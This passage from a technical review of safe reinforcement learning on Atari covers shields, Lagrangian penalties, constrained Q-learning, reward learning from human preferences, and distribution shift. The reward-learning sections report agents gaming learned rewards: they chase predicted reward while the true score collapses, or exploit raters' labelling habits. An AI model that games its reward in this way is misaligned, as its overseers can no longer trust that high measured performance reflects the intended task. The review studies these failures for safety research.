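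Neither system is a DQN, because the task policy outputs a probability for each action instead of a Q-value. The experiments are relevant to DQN mainly because the researchers also trained two DQN descendants for comparison.

For the shield, Goodall and Belardinelli added a cost predictor to the world model. It learns to output 10 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones, but it can output values in between. If it can't determine whether a laser will hit the player at step 7 or step 8, it can predict a cost of 5 for each, and the total will still be close to 10. A classifier that had to label each state safe or unsafe might miss the hit at both steps.

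A backup policy also learns in the same model to keep future costs low, regardless of the score. A designer who already has a safe manoeuvre, such as braking a car, could use that instead.

Simulating more than 15 steps would be unreliable because the model's errors accumulate. Two more networks, the safety critics, therefore estimate the cost that the task policy would incur after the simulation ends. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the benefit with a robot in a grid world where a conveyor belt leads into a vat of acid. If the robot looks only two squares ahead, it steps onto the belt every time, because it can't yet see the acid. A critic can learn from these accidents to assign a high cost to the belt itself. The shield uses the lower of the two critics' estimates, since overestimates would make it too cautious.

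At each decision, the task policy proposes an action and the shield simulates 512 runs that begin with it. A run $\tau$ counts as safe if

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{14} \gamma^{t-1}\,\hat c_t + \min\{V_1, V_2\} \;<\; 10\,\gamma^{29} \approx 9.17$$

where $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost at step $t$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the critics' estimates at step 15, and $\gamma = 0.997$. The limit is the discounted cost of a single violation at step 30, about two seconds into the future. If enough runs are safe, the agent plays the proposed action. Otherwise it plays an action from the backup policy.

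The formula has a weakness in the second half of this horizon. A critic estimates an average, so if there is about a 50% chance of a violation soon after step 15, the critic's estimate is about 5, well below 9.17, and the run counts as safe. The critics therefore trigger the shield only when a violation is almost certain by step 15, as it is for a robot on the conveyor belt.

The bounded-prescience shield searches for any safe path, whereas this shield tests only whether the task policy would stay safe if it continued. It does not check the backup action, so safety after a switch depends on how well the backup policy has learned. The check always takes $512 \times 15 = 7{,}680$ predicted steps per decision. Searching the emulator can take hundreds of times as many steps, which Goodall and Belardinelli considered too slow to use during training.

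### What 512 simulated runs can guarantee

The researchers wanted the probability of a violation within the horizon to be at most $\Delta = 0.1$. The simulated runs give only an estimate of that probability, so they allowed for an error of $\epsilon = 0.09$. An action passes if the share of safe runs is at least

$$1 - \Delta + \epsilon = 0.99$$

which means 507 of the 512 runs. Six unsafe runs are enough to call in the backup policy.

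Their Theorem 2 gives the number of runs $m$ needed to keep the estimate within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta = 2e^{-m\epsilon^2/2} = 2e^{-2.07} \approx 0.25$$

The theorem gives about 75% confidence for 512 runs, and 99% confidence would take 1,309 runs. For 512 runs, the first paper reports a failure probability of roughly 0.1 and the second reports 0.01. Both papers refer to other bounds but do not state them.

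The 75% is low largely because the theorem uses a general inequality that is loose for probabilities near 0 or 1. If 10% of the model's runs really ended in a violation, the chance of seeing five or fewer violations in 512 runs would be far below one in a trillion, so sampling error is not the main concern.

The model's own accuracy matters much more. Theorem 2 holds only if, in every state, the model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon/n$, which is 0.003 per step for a horizon of $n = 30$. Goodall and Belardinelli did not measure this error. They call the assumption "quite strong", though they suggest it may be needed only in states that matter for safety. Over 30 steps, errors of 0.003 can add up to 0.09, which is all of $\epsilon$. The proof includes only half of that because it averages over the steps, but a single unsafe step makes a run unsafe,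 so the limit should probably be 0.0015.

The guarantee would be weak even with a perfect model. An agent with a 10% risk of breaking its rule in every two-second window would break it in about 96% of one-minute stretches of play, since $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. The shield also offers little protection early in training, because the model, the cost predictor and the backup policy all start untrained, and the cost predictor needs examples of violations. The researchers suggest starting from recorded or expert play, but did not try it.

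### Violations in five games

In the first paper, shielding reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The second paper added three games and three agents: a version of DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, and two unshielded descendants of DQN, Rainbow and IQN. Every agent trained for 10 million decisions with sticky actions. The table gives the violations during training, followed by the best single-episode score.

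| Game | DreamerV3 | Shielded DreamerV3 | Lagrangian DreamerV3 | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 / 14,738 | 12,638 / 44,467 | 16,802 / 19,832 | 24,462 / 9,959 | 24,019 / 9,632 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 / 24 | 66,248 / 24 | 359,018 / 24 | 188,363 / 24 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 / 2,369 | 132,147 / 2,367 | 174,217 / 2,365 | 129,012 / 2,375 | 108,000 / 2,383 |
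| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 / 97,000 | 10,936 / 117,200 | 567,559 / 97,200 | 284,909 / 51,600 | 612,762 / 59,500 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 / 4,860 | 40,147 / 145,550 | 64,679 / 1,940 | 53,516 / 34,150 | 67,101 / 1,900 |

The shielded agent had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in all five games. It had 97% fewer in Kung Fu Master, where the rule forbids losing energy or a life, and 92% fewer in Double Dunk. The reduction was 45% in Seaquest, 33% in Assault and 21% in Enduro, a racing game in which the agent must not crash.

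Shielding reduced the number of violations from a very high level, but they remained frequent. Ten million decisions are about 185 hours of play, so the shielded agent still broke its rule about once a minute in Kung Fu Master and 12 times a minute in Enduro. The method is far from eliminating violations during training, which Saunders and colleagues did for simpler rules in two games.

Enduro is also the only game in which the shielded agent did worse than the DQN descendants. Rainbow crashed 108,000 times without a shield, while the shielded agent crashed 132,147 times, so changing the learning algorithm reduced violations more than adding a shield did. Rainbow's best score was also slightly higher. Goodall and Belardinelli have no firm explanation but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to the game.

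IQN did fairly well without a shield. It had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in every game except Assault, and less than half as many as Rainbow in Kung Fu Master. It also had more safe runs than any other trained agent that Giacobbe and Kroening tested. But Rainbow had slightly fewer violations than IQN in Assault and clearly fewer in Enduro.

The main weakness of these results is that each agent trained only once on each game, because computing time was short. Two runs of the same algorithm can differ a great deal, and a single run doesn't show how much. The direction of the effect is still fairly well supported. If shielding made no difference, the shielded agent would have fewer violations in about half of the comparisons. It had fewer in all seven comparisons across the two papers, which would happen by chance about once in 128 times. The size of the reduction in any one game is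 much less certain.

The scores are even less reliable, because each is the best of many episodes. In the first paper, shielding lowered the best Seaquest score from 11,400 to 7,040. In the second, it raised the best score from 4,860 to 145,550. Between the papers, the researchers changed the world model and relaxed the rule, which had at first allowed the submarine to surface with one diver on board only if its oxygen was low. Either change might explain the reversal, or it might be luck. These two runs don't show whether shielding helps or harms an agent's score in Seaquest.

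### The Lagrangian penalty

The Lagrangian agent represents the usual way of solving a constrained Markov decision process. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost, which must not exceed $d$. The method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ lowers the whole expression without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the expression's minimum is $J_R(\pi)$, reached at $\lambda = 0$. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the best one within the limit.

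For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. The agent can thus learn in the ordinary way from the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, use this rule to update the weight after each episode with total cost $C_{\text{ep}}$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C_{\text{ep}} - d)\big)$$

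In the driving game where ramming another car is worth 3.74 points, suppose the agent rams two cars per race, the limit is 0.5 per race and $\alpha = 0.1$. The penalty weight then rises by 0.15 per race and passes 3.74 after 25 races, when the penalty for ramming exceeds the reward. An agent that adapted at once would stop ramming, and the weight would fall by 0.05 per race until ramming was worthwhile again. In the long run, the agent would ram two cars in about one race out of four. This average meets the limit, but the agent would already have rammed 50 cars before the penalty first deterred it.

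On the Atari games, the Lagrangian agent had 59% fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in Double Dunk and slightly fewer in Assault and Seaquest, but 4% more in Enduro and 33% more in Kung Fu Master. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the method may be more sensitive to its settings. This is likely, because they took the default settings from work on Safety Gym. The weight started at one millionth, so a violation with a cost of 10 at first subtracted only 0.00001. The step size for raising the weight also started very low, and they do not report how high the weight eventually rose.

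The limit itself may have been too loose. It was about 9, and each violation had a cost of 10. If the agent discounted costs at the usual 0.997 per step, this limit allows roughly one violation every 370 steps, or 27,000 over the whole run. Plain DreamerV3 committed only 18,745 violations in Assault, so on average the penalty had nothing to correct in that game. So the Atari results are weak evidence that shields work better than Lagrangian penalties. They mostly show that a limit and a step size chosen for one set of tasks may not work on another.

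*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) made a fairer comparison a year later, training every agent five times in Safety Gym. On the simplest task, steering a point-like robot to a goal, the shielded agent had 9,354 violations and the Lagrangian agent 24,996. Their returns were 17.3 and 19.2, a difference within the margin of error. On a harder version, the shielded agent again had fewer violations (29,720 against 52,157) but also a lower return (10.6 against 15.8), a trade-off that the Atari games had not shown.

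The researchers also acknowledge that their Atari work implicitly assumed that the highest-scoring policy was safe. That assumption fails in Safety Gym, where the original shield gave very uneven returns. They think the two policies were working against each other. The task policy heads for a hazard, the shield brakes, and the task policy heads for the hazard again because nothing in its own training discourages it. They solved this by also penalizing the task policy for expected costs. When a safety rule conflicts with the task, a shield therefore seems to work better with a penalty than on its own.

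Lagrangian penalties have a further problem in a DQN. Girstl and colleagues trained a DQN, called SafeDQN, on $r_t - \lambda c_t$. Every Q-value then depends on $\lambda$, so after a large change in $\lambda$ the network must slowly relearn all its estimates. Their alternative, SafeDSR, learns a vector $M(s,a)$ that summarises which situations the agent can expect to encounter after an action. Multiplying this vector by one set of weights gives the expected reward $Q$, and multiplying it by another gives the expected cost $K$. The agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) - \lambda K(s,a)$, so a change in $\lambda$ takes effect without retraining. They tested both agents in a small maze with marked cost areas, where SafeDSR performed about as well as established methods and adapted within a few interactions when the cost areas changed.

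### Constraints inside the Q-learning update

A designer who knows which actions are safe in each state can stop a DQN from choosing the others. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows why filtering actions only when the agent acts can lead to a poor policy. In its example, the agent chooses between two paths. The upper path leads to a reward of 3 through a forbidden state, or to a reward of 1 by a permitted branch. The lower path leads safely to a reward of 2. An ordinary DQN values the upper path at 3 and takes it, but the filter then blocks the forbidden state and the agent gets only 1.

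Constrained DQN applies the restriction while the agent learns as well. The target takes the maximum over the set $S(s')$ of safe actions in the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The upper path is now worth 1 and the lower path 2, so the agent chooses correctly at the fork. The same problem can affect any shield added to an agent after training, including the bounded-prescience shield, because the agent's Q-values still include rewards that the shield prevents it from collecting.

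Some rules apply over a period of time, such as "at most two lane changes in ten seconds." To enforce them, Kalweit and colleagues train further outputs to predict the number of events over the next few steps, and remove actions that would exceed the limit. Because the horizon is fixed, the counts need no discounting, and the algorithm can use the rule without reformulating it.

The researchers tested the method on motorway driving in SUMO, a traffic simulator, with three actions: keep lane, move left and move right. The agents learned from 500,000 recorded transitions and had to stay close to a chosen speed. Only Constrained DQN drove fast and obeyed every rule at every step. An agent that applied the filter only when choosing actions never changed lanes. For agents with penalties, the researchers tried 50 random settings of the weights, and each setting produced either fast driving with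 many violations or slow driving with few.

However, this comparison provides little evidence about collisions, because a separate planner ruled out unsafe lane changes for the penalised agents too. They differed from Constrained DQN only on keeping right and on comfort. Kalweit and colleagues also trained an agent on recordings of real German motorways, but evaluated it in the simulator. It did as well as the simulator-trained agent in light traffic and worse with 50 or more vehicles.

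Constrained DQN needs the set of safe actions for every next state in its replay buffer. In motorway driving, a simple planner can identify which lane changes are safe, and driving straight on always counts as safe. An Atari experimenter would have to save the emulator's state with every transition and try each action from it, or train a classifier like the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues and accept a guarantee limited by the classifier's accuracy.

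Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, start from a system that already rejects forbidden actions, as some robots do when a motor is about to overheat. A plain DQN learns surprisingly little from a rejection. The state stays the same and the reward is 0, so the value of the forbidden action becomes

$$Q(s,a_{\text{forbidden}}) = 0 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

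If the best action is worth 1.00 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the forbidden one is worth 0.99, which is more than a permitted detour worth 0.95. The network needs a lot of experience to learn the 0.01 difference between the best action and the forbidden one, and meanwhile the agent keeps trying forbidden actions.

To fix this, they add a term to the DQN's loss that pushes the value of each forbidden action at least 0.1 below that of the lowest-valued permitted action. In the example, the forbidden action's value would have to fall to 0.85. A classifier trained on past rejections estimates which actions are permitted in each state. Like Saunders and colleagues' penalty for blocked actions, the margin works because rejection already prevents the agent from gaining anything from the action.

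Seurin and colleagues tested this in a small maze with 15 actions, only three of which worked in any one room. The plain agent, a Double DQN, reached the exit about 20% of the time, while the modified one attempted fewer forbidden actions and came close to the best policy. In a text adventure with 46 commands, the plain agent solved the game in about half the runs, and the modified one again did better. The forbidden actions in these tests were merely useless, such as picking up a sword that was not there. The method made learning faster, but the system that rejected the actions provided the safety.

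Neither Constrained DQN nor the loss for forbidden actions appears to have been tested on Atari in published work, so it is not known how they would compare with a shield on the games in the table. Research since 2024 has mostly used other environments. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers much stronger guarantees than a learned model can, but assumes that the designer knows the environment's safety-relevant dynamics. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to DQN. It combines a table of Q-values with a model, and when an action would prove unsafe within the next $N$ steps, it uses simulation to pick the best alternative. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the construction of shields for small grid worlds. In its tests, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking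 the rule throughout training, much like the unshielded Atari agents.

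## Rewards learned from human preferences

Penalties and shields require designers to define violations in advance, but some violations are easier to recognise than to define. Most people can see when a car in a racing game is driving recklessly, though it would be hard to write a program that detects recklessness from pixels. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the reward from people's judgements.

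### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's play. On Atari, each clip covers 25 decisions, or 1.7 seconds. The person picks the clip in which better things happen, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent learns from the model's predicted reward instead of the game score. The comparisons, the reward model's training and the agent's training all run at the same time, so people keep judging the agent's current behavior.

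The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a number to each step, based on the last four screens. The totals for two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ give the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_{t\in\sigma^1}\hat r_t}{\exp\sum_{t\in\sigma^1}\hat r_t+\exp\sum_{t\in\sigma^2}\hat r_t}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

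Suppose the agent shoots an enemy ship in the left clip and gets shot in the right one. The model's rewards add up to 1.2 for the left clip and 0.2 for the right, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the left clip is

$$\frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2}+e^{0.2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the person's choice. If the person picks the left clip, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If the person picks the right clip, the loss is 1.31 and training shifts the totals in the opposite direction, about 2.7 times as strongly. A single comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip mattered, so the network has to infer that from many comparisons. To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

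Contractors made 5,500 comparisons between short clips for each of seven Atari games, which took about five hours per game. The researchers blacked out the score display so that the network could not read it. They also tested a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with more points. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agent matched or came close to ordinary training in Beam Rider and Pong, but it never caught up in Breakout and Space Invaders. Human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, though each game had only one run with human raters. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

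People can also ask for behaviour that the score does not reward. In Enduro, where a driver scores by passing cars, the researchers used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to stay level with the other cars, which it did for much of the episode. The agent never received the score, so it had no incentive to pass them.

The agent in these experiments was trained with A2C, a version of A3C. Christiano and colleagues avoided DQN-style methods because they expected such methods to work less well with a reward that changes during training.

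### The same method with a DQN

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a DQN can also learn this way. Its replay buffer would normally hold rewards from outdated versions of the reward model, so they left rewards out of the buffer and computed them with the current model each time the agent drew a batch. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar fix for a DQN that learns from a language model's preferences, in which every stored reward is recalculated whenever the reward model changes.

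The agent, DQfD, extends DQN by learning from demonstrations, here three to nine games played by an expert tester. An extra term in the loss pushes the value of the expert's action above the values of the other actions. The agent then played for 50 million decisions while the reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at 750 an hour. Other runs used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons.

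Most runs used a simulated rater that followed the game's score. The table gives average scores with 6,800 simulated comparisons, plus automatically generated ones that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early play.

| Game | DQfD, learned reward | DQfD, true reward | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
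| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Agents trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye, but reached only about a third of their score in Hero and 4% in Seaquest. The learned reward was at a disadvantage because the simulated rater judged less than 1% of the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues report that combining preferences with demonstrations beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, though the figure in their abstract is only seven games out of nine. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents with preferences but no demonstrations made no progress.

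Seaquest is the most relevant failure for safety, because the agent never learned to surface for oxygen. The researchers had removed the signal that a game was over and had the simulated rater count the end of a game as a small penalty instead. The agent gained more from the extra time it could spend shooting by staying under water than it lost to the penalty. Learning the reward from comparisons did not prevent the penalty from being too small.

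Ibarz and colleagues also ran the experiment with human contractors. The scores were similar in most games and higher in Beam Rider, but clearly lower in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalized deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the time, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

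### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

If a reward model has captured what people want, it should be enough to train a new agent without further human feedback. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learning curves for these three games show the predicted reward rising while the true score collapses.

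The new agents had found behaviour that earned high predicted rewards but did not score well in the game. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to timing. The predicted rewards matched the true ones fairly well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. For example, if a model starts predicting reward slightly before the agent reaches a treasure, the agent may earn more by approaching the treasure repeatedly than by picking it up.

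The original agent had used the same reward model without this problem because the rater was still comparing clips of its play. When an agent begins to exploit a loophole, clips of the exploit appear in the comparisons, the rater rates them lower, and the model changes. A frozen model can't be corrected this way, and a new agent may explore situations that the first one never reached.

Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder case in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reported a similar problem in Pong, where a reward learned from ranked recordings favoured long games without a clear winner.

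Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that continuing feedback prevents it in Atari games. This seems right for exploits the raters would recognise and dislike. But continuing feedback did not stop the Pong and Breakout agents from letting the ball past the paddle, because the contractors' answers had made that rewarding.

Feedback given throughout training also arrives late. The contractors labelled new clips about every six hours. In that time the agent made about 1.2 million decisions, equivalent to 22 hours of play at normal speed. An agent could exploit a loophole for all that time before anyone saw it, which would be unacceptable if the exploit damaged a robot.

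The problem also occurs outside Atari. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found learned rewards that could not train new agents in small tabular tasks and continuous control. How badly the rewards failed depended on the reward model's design and the data. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing learned rewards by training new agents on them, since the original agent can score well even when the reward is flawed.

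Such errors can occur even with perfect labels. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted reward models directly to the true reward in small grid worlds. One learned reward differed substantially from the true one, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. In an altered world, the same learned reward would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal.

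### How well comparisons express a prohibition

Human comparisons of clips can teach an agent what to avoid without a written rule. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that shooting an enemy was good and that getting shot was "very bad". But the contractors could only choose a clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell", so they could not directly say how bad an event was. The model can learn this only from clips that show the event together with something good.

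Short clips make this difficult. In the earlier driving example, ramming another car brought in five points over the next 50 steps, worth 3.74 after discounting. A 25-step clip would show the collision and only two of those points. If people prefer a clip with neither the collision nor the points, their choice implies that the penalty for ramming should be more than two points. The model might still set the penalty above 3.74, but these comparisons don't require it to. Ibarz and colleagues describe the general problem that a rater gives the same answer whether the rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100.

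Rare violations are also hard to learn from because they seldom appear in the clips people compare. If an agent breaks a rule once in 100,000 decisions, or nearly two hours of play, a random clip has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of showing it. All 13,600 clips in the largest set of comparisons would contain only three or four examples, while the Blocker in Pong needed 120. Christiano and colleagues also trained their reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so early examples of an accident eventually dropped out, as they do from a DQN's replay buffer. Ibarz and colleagues kept every answer.

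Learning from comparisons replaces a written rule with an estimate of what people prefer. The agent maximises that estimate, including its errors. Because raters judge what the agent has already done, the method cannot prevent violations during training. Neither study counted violations, so their scores are only indirect evidence of whether agents did what the raters wanted.

### Measuring uncertainty about the reward

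A reward model usually gives one number per step, with no indication of how reliable it is. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this uncertainty in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, samples many reward functions that are plausible given people's preferences. If a policy does well under some of them and disastrously under others, the preferences are not enough to determine whether it is good.

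The method starts from 12 recorded games, ranked from worst to best, which give 66 pairs. A network learns to summarise each screen as 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$, and is then frozen. A reward function is a set of weights $w$ on these numbers:

$$R(s) = w^\top\phi(s), \qquad V(\pi) = w^\top\Phi_\pi$$

Here $\Phi_\pi$ is the expected total of $\phi(s)$ over a game played with policy $\pi$. The algorithm proposes small random changes to $w$ and tends to keep those that fit the rankings, measuring fit with the same preference formula as Christiano and colleagues. It produced 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop. Testing a policy also takes little computation, because one estimate of $\Phi_\pi$ gives the policy's value under every sampled reward. Brown and colleagues report the average of these values and, as a pessimistic estimate, the 5th percentile.

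The agents trained on the average reward in five games, with the score and number of lives hidden. They used PPO, a relative of A3C, so the experiment does not test DQN. They beat the best recording in all five games, for example scoring 391 against 32 in Breakout and 735 against 600 in Seaquest.

To see whether the pessimistic estimate could expose exploitation, the researchers tested policies that did nothing useful. They also tested partly trained agents and one fully trained on the most probable reward function.

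| Game and policy | Average prediction | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest partly trained agent | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, takes no action | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest partly trained agent | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, fully trained agent | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
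| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the inactive policy had the highest average predicted total reward because it lasted until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. Its predicted reward per step was about a nineteenth of the best agent's, but its game lasted 34 times as long. Its poor performance was clear from the 5th percentile of the predictions.

The same test failed in Breakout. The policy that never released the ball got a better pessimistic estimate than the weakest real player, while the fully trained agent, which scored 401, got by far the worst. Brown and colleagues think this happened because none of the recordings scored above 32, so the rankings gave no evidence about skilled play. A low estimate can mean that a policy is bad or just unfamiliar. An experimenter who used the test as a safety check would have rejected the best player and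 might have accepted the policy that never released the ball.

The researchers fixed this by adding one game from each of the two policies to the rankings. The fully trained agent's pessimistic estimate rose to 289.1 and the inactive policy's fell to −13.5. Two well-chosen examples therefore corrected the model, but a person had to supply them.

In another test, closer to checking a safety rule, a person played Enduro in four ways, including staying just behind the last car and ramming as many cars as possible. Both of these scored zero in the game, but the learned rewards were lower for ramming, both on average and at the 5th percentile. This result is only suggestive because there was just one recording of each style.

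Brown and colleagues warn that their bounds hold only if the 64 numbers capture what matters, the sampling works and the preferences are accurate. If the network has not learned to represent a hazard, every sampled reward will omit it, and the method will show no uncertainty about it. They used the pessimistic estimate only to judge finished policies and left training agents on it to future work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that, in the reward models used to train language models, a single reward value leaves out uncertainty about human preferences and leads to over-optimisation.

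### Reward exploitation in recent experiments

Much of the recent work on exploited rewards uses environments other than Atari. But Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, examined agents including DQN and Rainbow in 15 environments, five of them Atari games. Experts judged 2,156 episodes and found exploitation in 21.3% of all episodes and 28.7% of the Atari episodes.

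These figures are weak evidence about DQN. The agents learned from ordinary rewards, not from human preferences, and the paper doesn't describe how any Atari agent exploited its reward. It attributes the high Atari rate to discrete actions, but Atari differs from the simulated robots in many other ways. The experts labelled only a seventh of the 15,247 episodes, and the researchers' own detectors labelled the rest. The sampling is also unclear. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten runs of each combination would give about 20 episodes per run, yet the paper reports that exploitation began between episodes 200 and 800.

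*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human comparisons to learn a correction that is added to a hand-written reward, on the assumption that the original may be wrong about only a few transitions. This has the mathematical form of reward shaping, but the correction is meant to change which policy is best. On tasks known to be prone to reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The tasks did not include Atari games, but the approach would suit them, since the score already covers most of what a player should do and people would only have to correct it where it rewards something they want to forbid.

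## Trained agents in slightly altered games

Researchers tested nearly all the agents described so far in the same version of the game used for training. An agent that avoids collisions there may have learned to recognise an approaching car, or it may have learned only what to do on screens like those it has already seen. These two possibilities can look identical until the game changes, and a rule that the agent obeys only in the training version offers little protection after that. Researchers call such a change distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions in which an agent learned and those in which it is used.

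The usual test is to alter the game slightly and let the trained agent play without further learning. Sticky actions, by contrast, alter only the timing of the agent's moves.

### Other modes of the same game

Many Atari games have several modes and difficulty settings, which ALE now supports. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used them to test DQN. The games' original designers, not experimenters, created the modes.

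They trained DQNs on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, then measured the agents' scores in nine other versions. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch in each of those nine versions for the same number of frames. The table gives averages over five runs. Its third and fifth columns concern regularisation, a way to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

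| Altered version | Trained on default | Trained on default, regularised | Trained from scratch on altered version | Regularised, then trained further on altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, same, with harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 4,105 |
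| Hero, starting at level 10 | 34 | 30 | 326 | 211 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 | 96 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 1,034 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 | 920 |
| Space Invaders, hidden invaders | 179 | 290 | 518 | 583 |

DQN scored 31.4 in the default version of Freeway. Its score halved when some cars changed speed and fell almost to zero in faster traffic. Repeating the single best action, presumably "up", scores about 5 in that faster traffic, which is better than the trained agent did.

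Some of the altered versions are harder than the original games. The Hero agent had only reached level 3 or 4, so level 5 was new to it. The agents trained from scratch are therefore the fairer comparison, and they did better in eight of the nine versions. The exception was the Freeway version with harsher collisions, where neither agent learned to score.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested copies of the Freeway agent saved every 500,000 frames. In the two versions with faster traffic, the agent's score rose and then fell as training on the default version continued. An experimenter looking only at the default score would have had no reason to stop training.

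### Regularisation and further training

The researchers combined two kinds of regularisation. Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training, so the network cannot depend on a few of them. The other kind, $\ell_2$ regularisation, adds a cost for large weights to the DQN's loss:

$$L'(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

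Regularised agents scored higher in seven of the nine altered versions, though some of the gains were tiny. In the two Freeway versions with faster traffic, they also beat the agents trained from scratch. But their scores of 5.8 and 4.4 are close to the 5.0 and 4.2 that a player gets by repeating one action, so they may have learned little more than to keep moving up. The researchers also tuned the regularisation strength on Freeway, which makes a good result in that game less surprising.

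Regularisation helped more when the agent could continue learning. Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of agent by training them for another 50 million frames in each altered version, and the regularised agents finished ahead in all nine. They were also compared with agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames, the same total. In Freeway with faster traffic, the fine-tuned agent scored 25.4 and the agent trained from scratch scored 7.5. Training from scratch did better in Hero from level 5, scoring 5,027 against 4,105. Fine-tuning saves the most training when many altered versions can share the same initial training.

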